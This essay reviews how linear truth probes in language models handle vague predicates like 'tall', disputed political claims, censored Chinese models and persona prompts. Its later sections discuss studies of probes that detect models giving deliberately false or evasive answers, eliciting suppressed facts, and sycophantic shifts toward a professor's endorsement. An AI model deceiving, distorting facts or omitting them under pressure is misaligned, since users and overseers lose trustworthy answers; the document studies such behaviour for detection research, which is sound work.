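Emerson (2020) argues in *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?* that, in computer models of word meaning, it makes little difference whether a single concept is given a fuzzy value or a probability, since both lie between 0 and 1, but that the two behave differently in whole sentences.

Suppose "tall" has the value 0.5, so "not tall" has the value 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Under the usual fuzzy rules, "and" takes the minimum of the two values and "or" takes the maximum:

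tall and not tall: min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5

tall or not tall: max(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5

Under the rules of probability, the overlap between a claim and its negation is empty:

tall and not tall: 0

tall or not tall: 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 = 1

Supervaluationists agree with the second pair of verdicts, because by every cut-off the man is either tall or not, and never both.

MacFarlane adapts another test from Keefe, about two borderline men, Tek and Tim. Tek is 178 cm and Tim is 177 cm, and "Tek is tall" and "Tim is tall" have values of 0.5 and 0.4. "Tim is tall and Tek is not" should come out false, since Tim is shorter. But the minimum rule gives it min(0.4, 0.5) = 0.4, the same value as "Tim and Tek are both tall". If the values are probabilities instead, the first sentence gets 0, because no cut-off for "tall" includes Tim and leaves out Tek.

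The table gives the predictions for a model that knows all the heights.

| Theory | Tek is tall | Tek is tall and not tall | Tek is tall or not tall | Tim is tall and Tek is not | Coin A is shiny and coin B is old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism (as degree of belief) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Supervaluationism | neither | false | true | false | neither |
| Degrees of truth, minimum and maximum rules | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
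| Verities | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Contextualism with classical logic | 1 or 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 or 0 |
| Schiffer (vagueness-related belief) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Field | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A score of 0.5 for "Tek is tall" fits four of the seven theories. The compound sentences split those four into two pairs but can't separate epistemicism from verities, because both follow the rules of probability. A probe's scores could therefore match either theory perfectly without showing whether the model treats "tall" as having an unknown cut-off or no cut-off.

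The minimum rule also fails badly with Tim and Tek, while probability seems to score the two coins too low. The 0.5 for "tall and not tall" is easier to defend than it looks. Machina doubts that contradictions are always completely false, and experiments have found that speakers sometimes apply both "tall" and "not tall" to the same borderline man. Smith keeps classical logic by redefining what makes an argument valid, so "tall or not tall" can still be a logical truth when its value is only 0.5.

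The fourth column is probably the most useful for testing probes. A probe might give "Tek is tall and not tall" a score of 0 simply because the sentence has the form of a contradiction, regardless of Tek's height. "Tim is tall and Tek is not" doesn't have that form, so a probe that gives it a low score only when Tim is the shorter man must be using the heights. A man of 205 cm is a good control because "He is tall and not tall" should score 0 on every theory in the table. A probe that gives it 0.5 has trouble with compound sentences in general.

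### Higher-order vagueness

The ten cut-offs end at 183 cm, so a man of 183 cm is definitely tall and a man of 182 cm is borderline. This line is no more believable than a sharp line between tall and not tall. "Definitely tall" also leads to a new sorites argument, with the premises that a man of 205 cm is definitely tall and that any man 1 cm shorter than a definitely tall man is also definitely tall. Philosophers call the lack of a sharp line around the borderline cases higher-order vagueness. Fine describes Herbert, who is borderline bald, and James, who has slightly fewer hairs and may be a borderline case of a borderline case. Fine sees no natural place for this series to stop.

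A two-way probe with a threshold of 0.5 draws one sharp line. If its scores matched the shares of cut-offs, it would call a man of 178 cm tall and a man of 177 cm not tall. Adding a third class, "neither", replaces this line with two, one at each end of the class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same objection to three-valued logic and to supervaluationism, since the reasons for doubting one sharp boundary also apply to two. Mark Sainsbury concluded in 1990 that vague words have no boundaries, and that falling under a vague word is more like being attracted to a magnetic pole than fitting into a pigeonhole.

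Reporting the raw score avoids choosing a threshold, but if the score reaches 1, it must do so at some particular height, which leaves a sharp boundary there. A sigmoid avoids this boundary because it never quite reaches 1, but then even the man of 205 cm is not completely tall. Fine adds that a single number between 0 and 1 can't express that someone is a *clear* borderline case.

Several scores can describe a borderline case better than one. Suppose it is unclear whether the admissible cut-offs for "tall", in whole centimetres, run from 174 to 183 cm or from 176 to 185 cm. A man of 178 cm is tall by five of the ten cut-offs in the first range and three of the ten in the second, so his scores are 0.5 and 0.3. He is borderline on both ranges, which makes him a clear borderline case. A man of 183 cm scores 1 and 0.8, so it is unclear whether he is borderline at all. But it can also be unclear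 which ranges to use, and adding a third or fourth would not settle that.

Some philosophers think the problem has been misdescribed. Smith argues that so-called higher-order vagueness is a separate phenomenon that needs its own solution. Bolton (2018) argues in *Higher-Order Vagueness* that the standard definition of vagueness, which appeals to borderline cases and a lack of knowable sharp boundaries, is wrong partly because it leads to higher-order vagueness.

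Whoever is right, a researcher who trains a third class still has to choose examples. The researcher could sensibly label only clear cases, such as men of 195 to 205 cm as "tall" and men of 176 to 180 cm as "neither", and leave out everyone in between. The probe would still have a boundary somewhere in that gap. If it used height alone and assigned each man to the group with the nearer average, the boundary would be at 189 cm, halfway between 178 and 200. It would class a man of 188 cm as "neither", although he is tall by every cut-off in both ranges.

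## How could one tell whether a model treats a borderline case as vague?

A score of 0.5 for "A man of 178 cm is tall" fits several theories of vagueness, so a useful test has to score more than one sentence. Researchers who study vagueness in people have had the same problem, and their experiments suggest what to measure in a model and what can go wrong.

### Where people draw the line

Bonini, Osherson and colleagues (1999), in *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates*, asked students at Italian universities to give cut-offs for vague words. Some gave the smallest height that makes it true to say a man is tall, and others gave the greatest height that makes it false. In one study the averages were 179.6 cm and 164.1 cm, which leaves a gap of about 15 cm where neither answer applies. They also found gaps for "old" and "long".

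Bonini and colleagues, who included the epistemicist Timothy Williamson, attributed this gap to ignorance, although a supervaluationist would expect it too. They proposed that people treat "tall" as having a sharp boundary, don't know where it is, and avoid answers close to where it might be. To support this, they asked about sharp but unfamiliar boundaries, such as the average height of 30-year-old Italians, and found gaps there too.

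Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach, in *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, attribute the gap to the question's wording. The students had to name a height at or above which any man counts as "tall". Someone who puts the cut-off at 170 cm could truthfully write 180, or even 500. Canadian students given the original wording also left a gap, between 177.3 cm and 182.5 cm. With a clearer question, the smallest height for "tall" averaged 166.9 cm and the greatest height for "not tall" averaged 173.5 cm, so the two ranges overlapped. The gaps for "old" and "long" also disappeared.

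Some of the new answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 68 cm in one group, so the exact averages mean little. But the gap clearly depended on how the researchers asked the question, and a probe's score might depend on wording just as much.

### People who accept contradictions

Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, showed 76 Canadian students a picture of five men in a police line-up, with heights from 163 cm to 198 cm. The students judged four sentences about each man. These are their answers for the man in the middle, who was 5 feet 11 inches, or about 180 cm:

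| Sentence | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

More students accepted "tall and not tall" than accepted "not tall", one of its halves. Of the 34 who accepted the contradiction, 11 said both halves were false and only one said both were true. Neither probability nor the minimum rule for degrees of truth allows this, because both give "A and B" a value no higher than either half.

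Alxatib and Pelletier suggest that "tall" has a strict reading (tall by every acceptable cut-off) and a lenient one (tall by at least one). People normally choose the strict reading because it is more informative, so they reject both "tall" and "not tall" for a borderline man. On the strict reading, "tall and not tall" could never be true of anyone, so people switch to the lenient reading, which makes it true of exactly the borderline cases.

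Alxatib and Pelletier also argue against the ignorance explanation, because so few students chose "can't tell". A referee objected that students may have avoided this answer because it felt like giving up. They reply that people who believed in a hidden boundary should still reject "tall and not tall", which is false wherever the boundary lies. This is a good reply, at least if the students took the sentence literally.

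Serchuk and colleagues got a different result with text. They asked 350 students to imagine a woman on the borderline of "rich" or "heavy" and to judge sentences such as "Susan is rich and Susan is not rich". The contradiction was called true by 66 students and false by 195. These students chose from six answers, including "partially", instead of three, which may account for some of the difference. This study may be the better comparison for a text-only test, since language models also work from a written description.

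### What an average can hide

In *Contradictions at the borders*, Ripley (2011) showed 149 American students seven pairs of shapes, each a circle and a square, with the two closer together in each successive pair. Each student rated one sentence for all seven pairs, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). One of the sentences used was "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square."

The average rating peaked at 4.1, for the third pair. More than half of the students gave at least one pair a 6 or a 7, and the students' highest ratings averaged 5.3. The average for each pair was lower because students disagreed about which pair deserved the highest rating. So an average near 4, the midpoint of the scale, isn't good evidence that the contradiction is half true. A defender of degrees of truth could still say that a 7 sometimes expresses half-hearted agreement, but Ripley points out that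 we would then need another way to measure the degree.

Ripley's results also count against the idea that "near" changes its meaning halfway through the sentence. Students agreed about as much with "The circle both is and isn't near the square", where "near" appears only once. Some contextualists can accommodate this, but those who compare vague words to "you" or "now" can't easily.

Averages can also hide sharp switches. Huang argues that people sorting objects stop applying a vague word at different points in the borderline area, rather than reliably following sorites reasoning to its absurd conclusion. If ten people each switched abruptly at a different height, their average answer would still change gradually.

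The point at which the switch happens can also depend on the order of presentation. *Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color* reports an experiment in which people's use of colour words changed with the order of the colours, although the colours and the lighting stayed the same. Sometimes people kept the initial word for longer (hysteresis), and sometimes they switched sooner (enhanced contrast). *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization* looked for hysteresis in squares between green and blue and between yellow and orange, but mainly found enhanced contrast. A model could therefore show either effect. After a list of very tall men, the score for a man of 178 cm might rise because the earlier men were labelled "tall", or fall because he is short compared with them.

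### Vague words in language models

A search found no experiment that ran a truth probe along a sorites series and no measurements of how language models draw the line for vague words, but it was too narrow to show that none exist.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) argues that models, in their answers, often settle on one interpretation of an open-ended term and force borderline cases into definite categories. One example is an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT to screen its library books for depictions of "sex acts". The argument is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often this happens. It also leaves open whether the borderline status is missing from the model's activations or only from its answer, which a probe might help to determine.

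Inconsistent answers wouldn't prove that a model treats a case as vague either. Égré and Spector distinguish vague use of a word from use of a vague word. They imagine a speaker who calls a square a "rectangle" half the time and a "rhombus" the other half, though both words are precise and a square is a clear case of each. Similarly, a model that calls a man of 178 cm "tall" in half its answers may be choosing between two acceptable descriptions.

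### Why a smooth curve proves little

Suppose a researcher scores a series of sentences from "A man of 150 cm is tall" to "A man of 205 cm is tall", and the score rises gradually from near 0 to near 1. This curve is not enough to show that the model represents "tall" as vague, because a linear probe can produce it from height alone.

If each extra centimetre shifts the activation by roughly the same vector v, the score at height h is

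s(h) = s(178) + (h − 178)(θ · v)

where θ is the truth direction. This is a straight line, which the sigmoid bends into an S. If s(178) is 0 and θ · v is 0.2, the probe gives 0.004 at 150 cm, 0.31 at 174 cm, 0.5 at 178 cm, 0.73 at 183 cm and 0.996 at 205 cm. The word "tall" plays no part in the calculation. As long as the truth direction overlaps with the direction for height, the same curve could appear for "A man of 178 cm likes soup".

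Probes have made a similar mistake with numbers. Garg compares published results that include probes trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements. These probes were right only 7% of the time in LLaMA-2-13B and 55% of the time in the 70B model. The 13B probes were wrong so consistently that they must have been detecting something other than truth, perhaps which of the two numbers is larger.

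Noise can also turn a sharp boundary into a smooth curve. In Égré's model, a person makes a vague judgment by comparing a noisy impression of a magnitude with a personal criterion. Suppose Anna's criterion for "tall" is exactly 180 cm, and her impressions of height have a standard deviation of 3 cm. She will call a man of 178 cm tall about 25% of the time and a man of 183 cm tall about 84% of the time. But she would say yes at the same rates if asked the precise question of whether each man is at least 180 cm tall.

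Even if we could reliably measure how often someone calls a person "tall", that wouldn't measure how true it is that the person is tall. *Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making* (2015) makes this point with the example of Zora, who sometimes says that a number is "close to 1" and sometimes doesn't. The probability that she says so is a fact about her, and claims about that probability are simply true or false. They don't give a degree of truth to the claim that the number is close to 1.

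### A sorites test for a probe

A better test would compare the curve for "tall" with scores for negations, compound sentences and cases where we know what kind of uncertainty is involved. It could go like this:

1. Train a linear probe on easy facts, including negations, comparisons in both directions, and "and" and "or" sentences that join two different facts. The recipe that Poulis and colleagues use, logistic regression on the activation at the final token, would do. Leave out sentences like "Riga is in Latvia and not in Latvia", because labelling them false would teach the probe to reject every contradiction, whether or not it is about a borderline case.
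2. Fix the comparison group, such as adult men in one country, and score "A man of 178 cm is tall" at every height from 150 cm to 205 cm. Do the same for "not tall", "tall and not tall" and "tall or not tall". Add pairs of men 1 cm apart, with the sentence that the shorter one is tall and the other is not.
3. Check the clear cases. "Tall" should score high at 205 cm and low at 150 cm, and "short" should do the reverse. "At least 180 cm in height" should jump at 180 cm. If it climbs slowly instead, the blur comes from how the model or the probe handles numbers.
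4. Add a control for ignorance, using an invented word. Tell the model that a clerk has secretly picked a whole number from 174 to 183, each equally likely, and that a man is "brellish" if his height in centimetres is at least that number. "Brellish" then has a sharp boundary that the model can't know. Also run the series without the definition. If the score still climbs with height, the probe may be responding to height itself.
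5. Add a control for chance: "A fair coin has landed under a cup. It landed heads." If the probe gives this 0.9, a score of 0.5 for "tall" can't simply mean even odds.
6. Repeat everything with other wordings, other vague words and different orders of presentation, and look at each series separately before averaging.

The next table shows the expected scores if the acceptable cut-offs for "tall" are the ten whole-centimetre heights from 174 cm to 183 cm and the probe accurately reads whatever the model represents. For supervaluationism, the probe also has a third class.

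| Theory or alternative | "Tall" as height rises | "Tall" and "not tall" at 178 cm | "Tall and not tall" at 178 cm | "Tall and not tall" at 205 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism (as degree of belief), or verities | climbs from 0 at 173 cm to 1 at 183 cm | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Degrees of truth (minimum rule), or Schiffer | the same climb | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Supervaluationism | 0, then "neither" from 174 to 182 cm, then 1 | neither for both | 0 | 0 |
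| Contextualism with classical logic | jumps from 0 to 1 at a height that moves with the context | 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Field | 0 up to 182 cm, then 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict and lenient readings (Alxatib and Pelletier) | 0 up to 182 cm, then 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The probe detects only height | climbs gradually | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | close to 1 |

For a person who is 178 cm tall, a probe that detects only height gives the same scores as one that detects degrees of truth. The scores differ for a person who is 205 cm tall, because the height probe still gives "tall and not tall" a high score.

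"Brellish" should produce the scores in the top row, since its boundary is sharp but unknown. If "tall" produced the same scores, that would fit both the ignorance explanation that Bonini and colleagues proposed for people and verities equally well. New information could help separate the two explanations. If the prompt reveals that the coin landed heads, or that the clerk picked 176, the score should move close to 1. But no further measurement of the 178 cm man should settle whether he is tall. An epistemicist would also expect measurements not to help, so this test can separate "tall" from ordinary ignorance but not from incurable ignorance.

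The activations may show a difference that the scores don't. A researcher could train a second classifier to separate borderline cases from clear ones for "tall", "old" and "rich", then test it on "brellish". Because the borderline and clear sentences for each word differ only in the number, the classifier couldn't succeed by recognising unfamiliar words. It might still learn to detect middling numbers, so the clerk's range for this test should be about 190 to 199 cm, where every man is clearly tall. If the classifier picked out the men whose status as "brellish" was unknown, the model would seem to represent vagueness and ignorance in a similar way. If it failed on "brellish" but worked on a new vague word such as "heavy", that would be good evidence that the model represents them differently.

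## What do probes report on disputed factual claims?

Nearly all climate scientists accept that human activity is the main cause of global warming since 1950, because the evidence is overwhelming, but large parts of the public don't. Economists disagree among themselves about whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. A probe score of 0.5 would therefore be a bad answer for the climate claim, but it might be a good one for the minimum wage claim.

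### Truth, consensus or the model's belief?

To judge whether a probe's score is right, we first have to choose what it should represent. The main candidates are the truth, expert consensus and the model's own degree of belief.

| Target | Human-caused warming | The minimum wage | Where labels could come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | close to 1 | 1 or 0 for a precise version of the claim, but nobody knows which | decisive evidence |
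| Expert consensus | close to 1 | a middling score, since there is no consensus | surveys of experts |
| The model's belief | the probability the model assigns | the probability the model assigns | the model's answers when nothing pushes it either way |

The claim about warming should get the same score whether we judge by truth or by expert consensus. Claims like this also help test whether a probe tracks public opinion, because a probe that did would score them too low. A fair test set would need some claims that the left tends to resist and some that the right does. The first group could include the claim that nuclear power causes far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal, since nuclear power is less popular on the American left than on the right.

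The choice matters more for the minimum wage, where researchers have no agreed label even for a precise version of the claim. They could survey economists instead, but an average would hide whether economists disagree or are all unsure. The average would be 50% if half of them were 90% confident in the claim and half were 10% confident, and also if all of them were 50% confident.

The model's belief is probably the most realistic target here. A probe's only input is the model's activations, so its output can't reflect more information about the minimum wage than the model has. But belief is hard to label too because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, there is no well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what we think it knows.

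Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, propose a working definition. They count a model as believing a statement if any one of three conditions holds:

- the conversation contains clear evidence for the statement
- the model asserts the statement once a pressure to deny it is removed
- the model could not have done well on its training data without learning the statement

A model can believe a falsehood under this definition, so a good belief probe could give a true claim a low score. The second condition works well when a model has one answer that it is under pressure to hide. It is less helpful for claims about the minimum wage, since a chat model will often describe both sides even when it is under no pressure.

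### The LIAR experiment

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested whether probes and prompts could pick out factual correctness in political statements. They used LIAR, a dataset of statements from the American fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement had one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning. The two labels were uncorrelated, so a method that called all left-wing statements true and all right-wing ones false would be right about half the time.

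The team gave each statement to Llama 3.1 8B, together with a claim that the statement was either factually correct or politically left-wing. The model had to judge whether that claim was true or false. They compared several ways of getting an answer without training on LIAR's labels:

- asking the model directly, by comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False"
- bootstrapped prompting, which repeatedly feeds the model's own earlier answers back to it as examples
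- CCS
- principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the differences between the "True" and "False" activations vary most
- an easy-to-hard probe, trained with labels on comparisons of numbers in the hope that it would carry over to politics

When the question was about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the factual ones. When the question was about factual correctness, nearly every method's answers still did. The only exceptions were ensembles that combined many principal components, and these did not work reliably elsewhere. When they were supposed to detect sexual content in comments from a news site, their answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the sexual-content labels, or better. Without labels, a user could not tell whether an ensemble was detecting the intended property or a different one.

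The unsupervised probes, CCS and PCA, find a direction but don't determine which end of it means "true". The team used labels to choose the end that gave the higher AUROC, which helped these probes in a way that might not be possible in real use, where there might be no labels.

The experiment is less informative about the best probes trained on labelled data. The easy-to-hard probe was trained only on number comparisons, and Garg found that a classifier could solve these from the wording alone. Canavan and colleagues tried adding other datasets from Marks and Tegmark, but report only that this made little difference in preliminary tests on maths problems. They also chose the layer where CCS did best on maths problems, which may not be the best layer for political facts. A probe trained on varied facts and misconceptions might do better on LIAR.

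An 8B model may also lack many of the relevant facts. The wording of a senator's statement about a state budget often shows its political leaning, but checking the figures requires information the model may never have learned.

### Salience as an explanation

Canavan and colleagues hypothesise that the methods pick out whichever feature is most salient to the model, and that political leaning is more salient than factual correctness.

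Suppose the activations for political statements have one coordinate for correctness, which is 1 or −1 equally often, and one for leaning, which is 3 or −3 equally often. Correctness then has a variance of 1 and leaning has a variance of 9. If the two are uncorrelated, PCA's first component is leaning, because it has the larger variance.

A probe trained with labels can make the same mistake. Suppose that training on number comparisons gives correctness a weight of 1 and accidentally gives political leaning a weight of 0.4. Number comparisons have no political leaning, so the probe could classify them all correctly. On a political statement where correctness has a value of 1 or −1 and leaning has a value of 3 or −3, correctness adds 1 or −1 to the score and leaning adds 1.2 or −1.2, so leaning always determines the probe's verdict.

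The idea of salience comes from experiments by Farquhar and colleagues with "Banana", "Shed" and Alice's opinions of films. In another experiment, closer to politics, they asked a model to classify short texts by topic, after a few examples in which Alice answered correctly unless the topic was a company. She got those wrong on purpose because she "doesn't like capitalism". She gave no answer for the final text, so a probe could track what she would say only if the model had inferred it.

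On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer. The probes did fairly well on other topics. They differed only in their random initialization, so two researchers using the same method and data could have got opposite results. PCA mostly gave the correct answer in this experiment, despite Alice's view.

Farquhar and colleagues expected the problem to arise with real political views, because representing what different political groups believe would help a model predict internet text. The results on LIAR support that expectation. But Farquhar and colleagues also warned that a probe that seems to track a character's opinion may be detecting something simpler, such as whether two words in the prompt match. Similarly, a probe that tracks political leaning on LIAR may be detecting party vocabulary rather than a representation of what each party believes.

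Canavan and colleagues found further support for salience in school maths problems. They gave the model one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, then added a distraction to one of them at random. When a professor in the prompt endorsed an answer, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2.

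We would expect this pattern if a professor's opinion is more salient than punctuation, but the researchers inferred salience from the same drops in accuracy it is supposed to explain. It would be better to measure salience separately, for example by how much of the variation in the activations each feature accounts for. The model may also have treated the professor's opinion as evidence, as with the sycophantic answers that Ying and colleagues studied. This is less of a concern for political leaning, because a statement's leaning alone is usually poor evidence of its truth.

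### How contestable are the fact-check ratings?

The labels in LIAR come from PolitiFact's journalists, who judge more than literal truth. They use six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a "half true" statement as partly accurate but missing important details or taking things out of context. A "mostly false" statement contains some truth but omits facts that would give a different impression. A probe that perfectly detected literal truth could therefore disagree with the ratings when a statement was accurate but misleading.

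Ratings in the middle of the scale are especially hard to assign when a probe has only two labels. PolitiFact called its "mostly false" rating "barely true" until 2011. According to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), it changed the name to avoid misinterpretation but kept the meaning. Someone sorting the ratings by name could therefore have labeled the same statement true in 2010 and false in 2012.

Random errors in the ratings wouldn't explain the LIAR result, however. If a fifth of the ratings were wrong at random, a perfect truth probe would match 80% of them, but it would still match the leaning labels only about half the time.

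Biased ratings could be a bigger problem, because a dataset that balances ratings across the parties can still contain more true statements from one party than the other. Suppose fact-checkers rate half of 100 left-wing statements and half of 100 right-wing statements true. If they are too generous to the left and too harsh on the right, more of the right-wing statements are actually true, and even a perfect truth probe will partly match the labels for political leaning.

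But the bias would have to be very large to explain this result. If only 25 of the left-wing statements and 75 of the right-wing ones were really true, the probe would match 75% of the ratings and 75% of the leaning labels. Even a tie like this would require the fact-checkers to be wrong about a quarter of all the statements, always in favour of the same side. It seems much more likely that the methods followed political leaning.

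### Truthfulness training and political leaning

Two years earlier, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found that training on uncontroversial facts could give reward models a political lean. Reward models score texts and help to train chatbots. The team trained models of three sizes on each of four sets of facts and falsehoods, covering general knowledge, science, common misconceptions and very obvious facts. The team then used these models to score 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on the same topics.

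In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, left-wing statements got higher scores on average. The gap was usually larger in larger models. Political content in the training data can't easily explain this lean, since it made up about 2% of the misconceptions dataset and less than 1% of the others, and the team removed what they found. They also trained a simple model on short sequences of words. Its results suggested that style might explain the lean for the dataset of obvious facts, but not for the other three.

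The lean varied by topic. Adding each topic's estimate to the overall one gives a leftward lean of 0.066 units of reward for climate change, 0.014 for the minimum wage and 0.232 for labour unions, and a rightward lean of 0.031 for taxation. These results give little support to the idea that the lean reflects the evidence. The lean was larger for climate change than for the minimum wage, but neither topic differed significantly from the baseline, and it was much larger for labour unions, where many of the disagreements are about values.

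Training a reward model changes the whole model, while a truth probe is a small classifier fitted to a model's activations. The same identification problem arises for both, so a reward model's scores on political statements depend on associations the model already had.

Later work suggests that those associations could come from the training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones in the training data of several open models. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated with the models' stances at 0.88. Eight issues is a small sample, and the correlation doesn't show that the data caused the models' stances, but we would expect such a correlation if it did.

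Others have tried to reduce the lean by further training. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a model is trained on political answers labelled with one of four editorial profiles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Prompting it with the label "UNBIASED", which was not used in training, is then meant to produce more even-handed answers. Even if this works, balanced answers don't guarantee balanced activations, so researchers would still have to test a probe on the new model.

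Which way a probe's scores lean may also depend on the prompt. Kozlowski and colleagues tested this by giving a model liberal and conservative personas.

### Settled facts in censored models

Some claims are politically sensitive even though the facts are settled. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or distort subjects such as the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. These models are useful for testing probes because outsiders can label the answers, and because the conflict between the information stored in the model and its output was created by the developers rather than the researchers.

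In March 2026, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models on 90 questions about 12 such subjects (*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*). They compiled more than 1,500 reference facts from the answers of GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, and used another model to check the facts. The Qwen models often gave false answers but sometimes gave correct ones, which is good evidence that they had the information.

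The researchers got the models to state more facts about the censored subjects by changing the prompt or training the models to be honest about unrelated subjects. With honesty training, the smaller Qwen model gave 73% of the facts over ten attempts, up from 26%. For DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, putting 16 truthful answers to general questions before the sensitive question raised the share from 26% to 92%. None of the added material was about the censored subjects, so the facts must have come from the models themselves.

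They also trained linear probes to detect false answers, using 306 pairs in which the same true sentence followed an instruction to be accurate in one case and inaccurate in the other. These probes look for signs that the model is trying to be inaccurate, which isn't quite the same as looking for signs that a sentence is false.

| | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| False answers the probe flagged | 85.7% | 68.7% |
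| Truthful answers the probe flagged | 43.0% | 3.2% |
| Balanced accuracy of the probe | 71.3% | 82.7% |
| Balanced accuracy of asking the model | 86.3% | 83.2% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on false and truthful answers, so guessing scores 50%. Asking the larger model to assess the answer as if another model had written it worked much better than the probe. For the smaller model, the two methods worked about equally well, and the probe took less compute.

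Casademunt and colleagues take the probes' success as further evidence that the models represent the truth about the censored subjects. That is plausible, but the same probes did little better than guessing on TruthfulQA, with AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.53. The probes may be detecting something specific to evasive political answers, such as an official tone.

A model can also handle statements about the same subject differently. In *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026), an 8B model strongly favoured the true statement that the Chinese government used the military against civilian protesters in 1989. But it just as strongly favoured false statements over the true one that China censors discussion of the Tiananmen massacre. So a probe that works on one fact about Tiananmen may not work on another.

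### A stronger result in October 2026

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on a much larger and more varied dataset, then tested them on the same 90 questions. The dataset contained 163,016 conversations, labelled by whether the model made a statement that it should have known was false. Most of these falsehoods contradicted something earlier in the conversation. The probes ranged from averaged linear probes to a small neural network that read many tokens and layers.

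The team sampled answers from five Qwen3.5 models and Kimi K3, another Chinese model. Claude Haiku 4.5, an uncensored model, rated each answer from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to contain a falsehood. The team counted answers above 90 as deceptive and those below 10 as honest. They then added a question asking whether the model had been truthful, and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

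In the models with at least 9 billion parameters, all four kinds of probe had an AUROC of 0.98 or more. In the 2B model, their AUROC was 0.61 to 0.80. The model's own preference between "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.96 in the Qwen models and 1.00 in Kimi K3, so the probes improved on it in the larger Qwen models but could not in Kimi K3.

The probes' thresholds transferred less well. Using only the score for "Yes", the team set each probe's threshold to flag 5% of honest conversations like those in its training data. On Kimi K3, the two most complex probes flagged every deceptive answer and no honest ones, but the averaged linear probe flagged only 17% of the deceptive answers.

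These results are much better than those on LIAR, but the test was easier in some ways. The models had probably learned the relevant facts, and the researchers left out the 81% to 92% of answers that the judge did not rate as clearly honest or clearly deceptive. The honest answers came from only 2 to 22 of the 90 questions, depending on the model, so a probe that reacted to a question's subject could look better than it was. Comparing "Yes" with "No" for the same answer should reduce this problem.

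In both censorship studies, the probes tested whether an answer was false but did not recover the missing facts. This is a serious limit because much political censorship works by omission. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek on 646 sensitive topics and found that it blocked only 12 outright. On others, it left out critical material or substituted official rhetoric. Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately exclude misleading but true statements from what their probes should detect. An answer about Tiananmen Square that accurately describes only its size and architecture could therefore pass.

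## Does a probe's verdict depend on the viewpoint the model has adopted?

It can, at least for controversial claims. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe scored most liberal claims on subjects such as climate change and election integrity as true. When the model was prompted to answer as a conservative, the same probe scored most of the same claims as false.

### The persona experiment

Kozlowski and colleagues created these viewpoints with one-sentence prompts, "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" and "Respond as an American conservative Republican". They trained their probes with no persona and only on uncontroversial material. They used the Wikipedia facts described earlier for truth, and 8,000 first-person actions in matched pairs for morality, such as truthfully telling a supervisor that one is too sick to work, and lying about it.

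They compared three kinds of probe:

- The linear probe is a logistic regression on the whole activation.
- The sparse-autoencoder probe uses only eight features. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large stock, ideally with one meaning each.
- The word probe combines the activations of hand-picked words, such as "accurate" and "mistaken" for truth, or "virtuous" and "wicked" for morality. This makes it less likely to pick up an accidental feature of the training sentences.

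They then applied the probes to 360 controversial factual claims on 12 topics and 300 controversial actions on 30 topics, including abortion, gun ownership and labour unions. The items came in opposing pairs, with liberals expected to endorse one and conservatives the other.

On ordinary held-out items with no persona, the probes were 94% to 99% accurate for truth and about 99% accurate for morality. The personas barely changed their accuracy, except that the sparse-autoencoder probe for truth fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

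On the controversial items, by contrast, the median score for liberal factual claims with no persona was 86% on the linear probe and 68% on the sparse-autoencoder probe. The liberal persona raised these to 98% and 75%. Under the conservative persona, the median fell well below 50% on all three probes. Conservative factual claims scored higher under the conservative persona than under the liberal one, but many were still classified as false. The model's answers followed the same pattern, since it rarely denied that climate change is real, even under the conservative persona.

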